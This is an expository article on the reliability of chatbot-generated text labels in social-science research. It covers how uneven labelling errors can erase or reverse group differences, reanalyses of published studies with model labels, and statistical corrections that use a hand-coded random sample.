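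A model can also pass a test against all the annotators together but fail against one group. Omar and colleagues checked this using safety ratings of chatbot conversations and data on the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels mixed all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of the 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Failing means the test didn't show that the model was close enough to the annotators, which can happen because the model is biased or because the ratings are too noisy to tell. Alpha among all the annotators was only 0.20, so noise is a real possibility, and more Latinx annotators would be needed to find out.

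## Published analyses rerun with chatbot labels

Most researchers who label texts want to use the labels in an analysis, for instance to test whether one newspaper supports a policy more than another. Even when a chatbot's labels match human labels on nine texts in ten, the analysis can produce a different result, because the result depends on which texts the chatbot gets wrong.

### How accurate labels can give a wrong result

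Suppose two newspapers each publish 5,000 articles about a city's congestion charge. Careful coders would find that 18% of the first paper's articles favour the charge, compared with 30% of the second's. The first paper often uses sarcasm, so a chatbot labelling the same articles wrongly marks 14% of that paper's articles as favourable and misses another 2% that are. In the second paper, it makes each kind of mistake on 2% of the articles. The chatbot labels about 90% of all the articles correctly, but it marks 30% of each paper's articles as favourable, so the 12-point difference disappears.

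For any comparison of two groups,

measured difference = true difference + difference in average error

where a wrongly added label counts as +1 and a missed one as −1. Here the average error is 12 points in the first paper and zero in the second. More articles wouldn't help. With 5,000 articles from each paper, the usual margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 points either way. With 500,000 it would be 0.18 points, around the same wrong answer of zero.

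Errors do less harm when their rates are the same in both groups. The difference then shrinks but keeps its direction:

measured difference = true difference × (recall − false-alarm rate)

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared the two situations in a simulation of 10,000 patients, half on a new antibiotic and half on an older one. Three simulated annotators checked the patients' notes for a bad reaction. About half the patients on the new drug had one, compared with about 30% of those on the older drug. In the table below, the reported percentages of reactions follow from the annotators' error rates, and the last column gives the new drug's estimated effect in a logistic regression.

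| Annotator | Accuracy | Reactions reported, new drug | Reactions reported, older drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

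The last two annotators are almost equally accurate, but one makes the new drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The annotator with random errors came closest to the true effect, with an estimate off by 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the last annotator. The order could change with slightly different error rates, so the simulation is not a reason to prefer inaccurate annotators.

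Chatbots do make uneven errors like these. For example, GPT-4 exaggerated the difference in agreeableness between men and women on Facebook, and party names changed how models labelled statements about immigration.

### Thousands of hypotheses tested twice

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often chatbot labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, including 11 tasks based on the tweets and news articles that Gilardi's team used. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, and the open ones ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

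The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, they compared how common economically right-wing statements were in Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether tweets containing the word "Trump" were more likely to present content moderation as a problem. Nearly half the groupings used recorded information such as the author's gender or party, and the rest used keywords. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if only one of the two results was statistically significant, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

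Conclusions were wrong 31% of the time for the largest models and 50% of the time for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Always reporting "no difference" without reading the texts would therefore be wrong 50% of the time, the same as the smallest models.

The most common error was missing a significant difference that the human labels showed, which happened for 31% to 59% of such hypotheses, depending on model size. Models also found differences that the human labels didn't show, and sometimes reversed the direction of a difference. Even when a model's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimate of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

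The risk was 5% for detecting humour, but above 65% for some models and prompts on political ideology and news frames. It approached 70% for results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. More accurate labels lowered the risk, but the task affected it more than accuracy did. The choice of prompt explained very little of the variation across all the hypotheses, though individual results could still depend on it. A researcher who tried several models and prompts but reported only the most convenient result could usually get the desired conclusion.

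In the 31% figure, a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion, although the evidence has hardly changed. Published main findings may be further from the significance threshold than hypotheses made by splitting texts on a keyword, and so less likely to change. The study had no second team of human coders, so it can't show how often a second set of human labels would have changed the conclusions. Its models are now old, with none newer than 2025.

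Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is weak evidence that choosing tasks on which people agree offers no protection, because agreement varied little in their data. They had removed any text on which the coders disagreed, which left perfect agreement on most of the tasks with a known alpha. Another 14 tasks had only one reference label per text.

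### Fourteen political science papers

In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models relabel the texts used in 14 papers from leading political science journals, then reran the original analyses. In a summary posted online, Yang (2025) reports that the models' labels had low reliability against the original labels and only moderate reliability against each other. The estimates varied a lot between models and often changed the original conclusions. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt helped only slightly.

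That summary gives no figures. An unsigned set of reading notes, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, reports an alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 between the models' labels and the original ones, and of 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, reports that the sign or significance of an estimate differed from the original in 37% of cases. These numbers fit Yang's own description but are less secure than it, because the notes are secondhand.

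The 37% is close to Baumann's 31%, but they measure different things. The smallest model in the political science study had 4 billion parameters, and those with at least 12 billion were reportedly more reliable. A researcher who tested several models and discarded the worst should therefore do better than 37%, but the average over all 15 models doesn't show by how much.

### An education trial and Russian television news

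Yang and Wang reran two more published analyses with eight models. The first analysis was of a trial of literacy lessons involving 5,494 American pupils in first and second grade. Based on trained raters' scores of the children's argumentative writing, the lessons improved social studies essays with an effect size of 0.44. The improvement was also significant with each of the eight models' scores, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. For science essays, the estimates from the models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

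Random scoring errors could explain why every model's estimate for the social studies essays was too low. Such errors widen the spread of the scores, and researchers usually express effects like this one relative to that spread. But random errors don't easily explain the order of the models. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73, compared with 0.65 for Gemma's), yet they gave a smaller effect than Gemma's. A researcher who chose the model that agreed best with the human raters would therefore have got an estimate further from the human result than Gemma's.

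The second analysis covered the main evening news on Russian state television. Rozenas and Stukal had argued that the broadcaster credits Russian officials with good economic news and blames foreigners or world markets for bad news. Using labels from crowd workers, they found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to connect officials with good news than with bad. Labels from several of the eight models reproduced this finding, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it.

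Gemma disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B about half of the news fragments. Occasional slips can't explain that much disagreement, and the models probably applied different criteria for attributing news to an official. An annotator has to decide, for instance, whether a minister merely announcing a fall in exports counts as attribution. The crowd workers who produced the original labels had to make the same decision. The reanalysis therefore shows that the finding depends on the annotator, but not which annotator is right.

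Gemma came closest to the human result in the education trial, but doing well in one analysis did not predict how well it would do in another.

Yang and Wang advise researchers to rerun their main analysis with several strong models. This would have exposed the problem with the Russian news, but it can't reveal errors that all the models share. In the education trial, it would have shown that the lessons worked and that the size of the effect was uncertain. But every model gave a lower estimate than the human raters, so the models' average would also have been too low.

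Running a single model repeatedly shows how much its results vary, but can't expose errors it makes every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend looking at the spread of the final estimates as well as the F1 scores, because F1 can stay the same while a few influential texts change labels and move the estimate. Researchers may not be able to repeat the runs later, because models change often. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT in the eight months to March 2025.

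### Why human-level agreement doesn't settle the matter

These results seem to conflict with *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where most models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. Both that study and the one by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu used 14 political science papers and more than a dozen models. Several differences between the studies explain much of the apparent conflict.

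Some of the original labels in the second study came from trained classifiers, which also make mistakes. In Pangakis and Wolken's tests, BERT trained on 1,000 human labels had a median F1 of 0.62 against the human coders. F1 is the same whichever of the two sets of labels is treated as correct. So if a study treated BERT's labels as correct on a task with that score, a chatbot that agreed with the human coders on every text would also get only 0.62.

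The annotators' instructions differed too. Nakamura's students and models used the same written codebook, whereas the original coders may have followed rules that the published article left out. This matters less for some labels than for others. Three of Nakamura's 14 papers had original human labels for the same yes-or-no concept that the three students labeled, and those labels differed from the students' no more than the students' differed from one another.

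Rare labels lowered some of the alphas in Nakamura's study and, according to the notes on the other study, also explain its low values. But a low alpha on a rare label is still a warning that results may depend on the annotator. If only 50 texts in 1,000 qualify and annotators disagree about 40, they agree on 96% of the texts, but a comparison of who wrote the qualifying texts could easily change depending on whose labels are used.

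The main reason is that human coders often agreed poorly with each other. On the seven less reliable labels, alpha among Nakamura's students averaged 0.28, in the middle of the range given in the notes for agreement between chatbots and the original labels. When human agreement is that low, a chatbot can match it, but both the chatbot's labels and the human labels can still be too unreliable for a regression.

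A second human team might therefore have changed some of the published conclusions too. Nakamura and colleagues mention that Yang's team did add their own labels as a check, after coding 20 texts together and reconciling their differences. Baumann's study and the reanalyses of the education trial and the Russian news compare several models with a single set of human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise an earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling for similarly comparing several models with one pool of crowd workers, because a single pool will naturally vary less. They suggest using several pools of coders as well as several models.

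Baranski and colleagues recoded three papers using new human coders and models, and the papers' main conclusions held with either set of labels. This is encouraging for both humans and models, though there is little evidence on new human coders.

Replacing a team with one chatbot also risks repeating the same mistake throughout the collection, a risk that agreement scores don't measure. If three people share the coding and one of them misses sarcasm, the mistake affects only about a third of the texts.

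### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

Researchers can measure a chatbot's errors and remove their average effect. They have the chatbot label every text, draw a random sample, and have people label the sample without seeing the chatbot's answers. Then

corrected estimate = average chatbot label, all texts + average of (human label − chatbot label), sample

Suppose the chatbot calls 30% of 10,000 texts favourable, and people label a random 500. Among those 500, the chatbot wrongly calls 40 texts favourable and misses 10 that are. The correction is the average over the 500 texts, counting −1 for each of the 40, +1 for each of the 10 and 0 for the rest. That gives −30/500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 24%.

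The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√((0.10 − 0.06²) / 500) = 1.4 points

where 0.10 is the proportion of sampled texts on which the chatbot was wrong. If the researcher ignored the chatbot and used only the 500 human labels, the share would still be 24%, but the standard error would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 1.9 points. To get down to 1.4 points with human labels alone, people would have to label about 950 texts. The chatbot's labels have saved them about 450.

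The same procedure recovers the difference between the two newspapers, which the chatbot's 10,000 labels had not shown. Suppose the 500 texts are 250 articles from each paper. In the first paper, the chatbot has wrongly marked 35 articles as favourable and missed 5 that were, so the correction is −12 points. In the second, it has made 5 mistakes of each kind, so the correction is zero. The corrected shares are 18% and 30%, a difference of 12 points. The standard error of that difference is 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the hand labels alone, so the researcher can be confident that the difference is real.

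*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) describes the two best-known versions of this idea, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues) and design-based supervised learning (Egami and colleagues). Both combine many chatbot labels with a smaller set of expert labels to get an unbiased estimate, and they work for regressions as well as simple shares.

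In design-based supervised learning, the researcher runs the regression on a corrected value for each text. A text outside the sample keeps its chatbot label. For a text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the chatbot's label from the human label, divides the difference by the text's chance of selection, and adds the result to the chatbot's label. With 500 texts sampled out of 10,000, that chance is 1 in 20, so an article that the chatbot wrongly labelled favourable (1 instead of 0) gets a value of 1 − 20 = −19. That value is meaningless as a label for one article, but because each sampled text represents 20, the average over the collection is the correct 24%.

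The method requires no assumption about why or where the chatbot goes wrong, but the sample must be chosen at random with known probabilities. Researchers can select more of the texts on which models disagree, as long as they know each text's chance of selection and divide by it. They can't use texts that somebody picked as good illustrations. They should also draw a new sample after revising the prompt, because the chatbot will usually make fewer errors on the texts used to tune the prompt than on the rest.

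### When correction gains little

Correction can't get much information out of poor labels, and the basic version above can give a less precise estimate than the hand-coded texts alone. Suppose 2% of texts should get a label, and the chatbot wrongly applies it to 4% of the collection and misses it on 1%. With 500 hand-coded texts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.6 for the hand labels alone.

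Researchers can avoid this by giving the chatbot's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, and a collection much larger than the sample, the standard error is

standard error from hand labels alone × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the chatbot's labels and the human ones. The table shows how many hand labels it would take to match the precision of 500 hand labels combined with a chatbot.

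| Correlation with human labels | 500 hand labels plus the chatbot are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 507 hand labels |
| 0.41 | 601 |
| 0.50 | 667 |
| 0.76 (the example above) | about 1,170 |
| 0.90 | about 2,630 |

For a yes-or-no label that both annotators use equally often, this correlation is nearly the same as alpha. The first two rows give the two ends of the range in the notes on Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu. If those figures are right, a chatbot would have been worth between 7 and about 100 extra hand labels to a researcher who already had 500, so the money for a task like that is better spent on coders.

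Studies disagree about how many hand labels correction needs. Yang says it takes a sample of 600 to more than 1,000 for the benefits to outweigh the loss of precision. *Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes* reports consistent improvements with as few as 20 expert labels, especially where an estimate from the expert labels alone would be very uncertain. The two claims use different standards. In the example above, correction with 20 hand-coded texts would cut the standard error from 9.5 points to 6.9, an improvement on using the 20 labels alone. But the researcher would still know only that the share was between about 10% and 38%, which looks like a large loss of precision compared with the chatbot's uncorrected 30%, which seems very precise.

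Baumann's team also found that correction brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. They report that as few as 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. A test on 100 texts seldom finds any difference, real or false, which helps explain the low rate. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% for the largest models. This comparison also favours the human labels, because they were the reference and so could cause errors only when the sample was too small.

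Missing a real difference is still better than confidently reporting a false one, because readers can see from a wide margin of error how little the study has established. Better chatbot labels would reduce the loss of precision. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of that precision by combining several open-weight models' labels before correcting them.

### The assumption of one true label

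These corrections treat the hand labels as correct. If the coders misread sarcasm, the corrected estimate will include their errors, and a different pair of coders could produce a different estimate. The corrections therefore improve an estimate only if the coders' labels are more accurate than the chatbot's. Careful coding matters even though the sample is small, and two trained people can label 500 texts separately and then discuss them.

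Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single correct label even after such a discussion. Suppose the coders decide that 40 of the 500 texts could reasonably go either way, and they had labelled 15 of those favourable. Counting all 40 as unfavourable lowers the corrected share from 24% to 21%, and counting them all as favourable raises it to 29%. The standard error of 1.4 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

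For ranges like this, Nakamura and colleagues advise coders to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second reading. At worst, this makes the range wider than necessary, whereas calling too few texts ambiguous can make it too narrow.

Ambiguous texts can also be more common in one group than in another. If all 40 came from the sarcastic newspaper, its share of favourable articles would be between 12% and 28%. The other paper's share would stay at 30%, so the difference could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.
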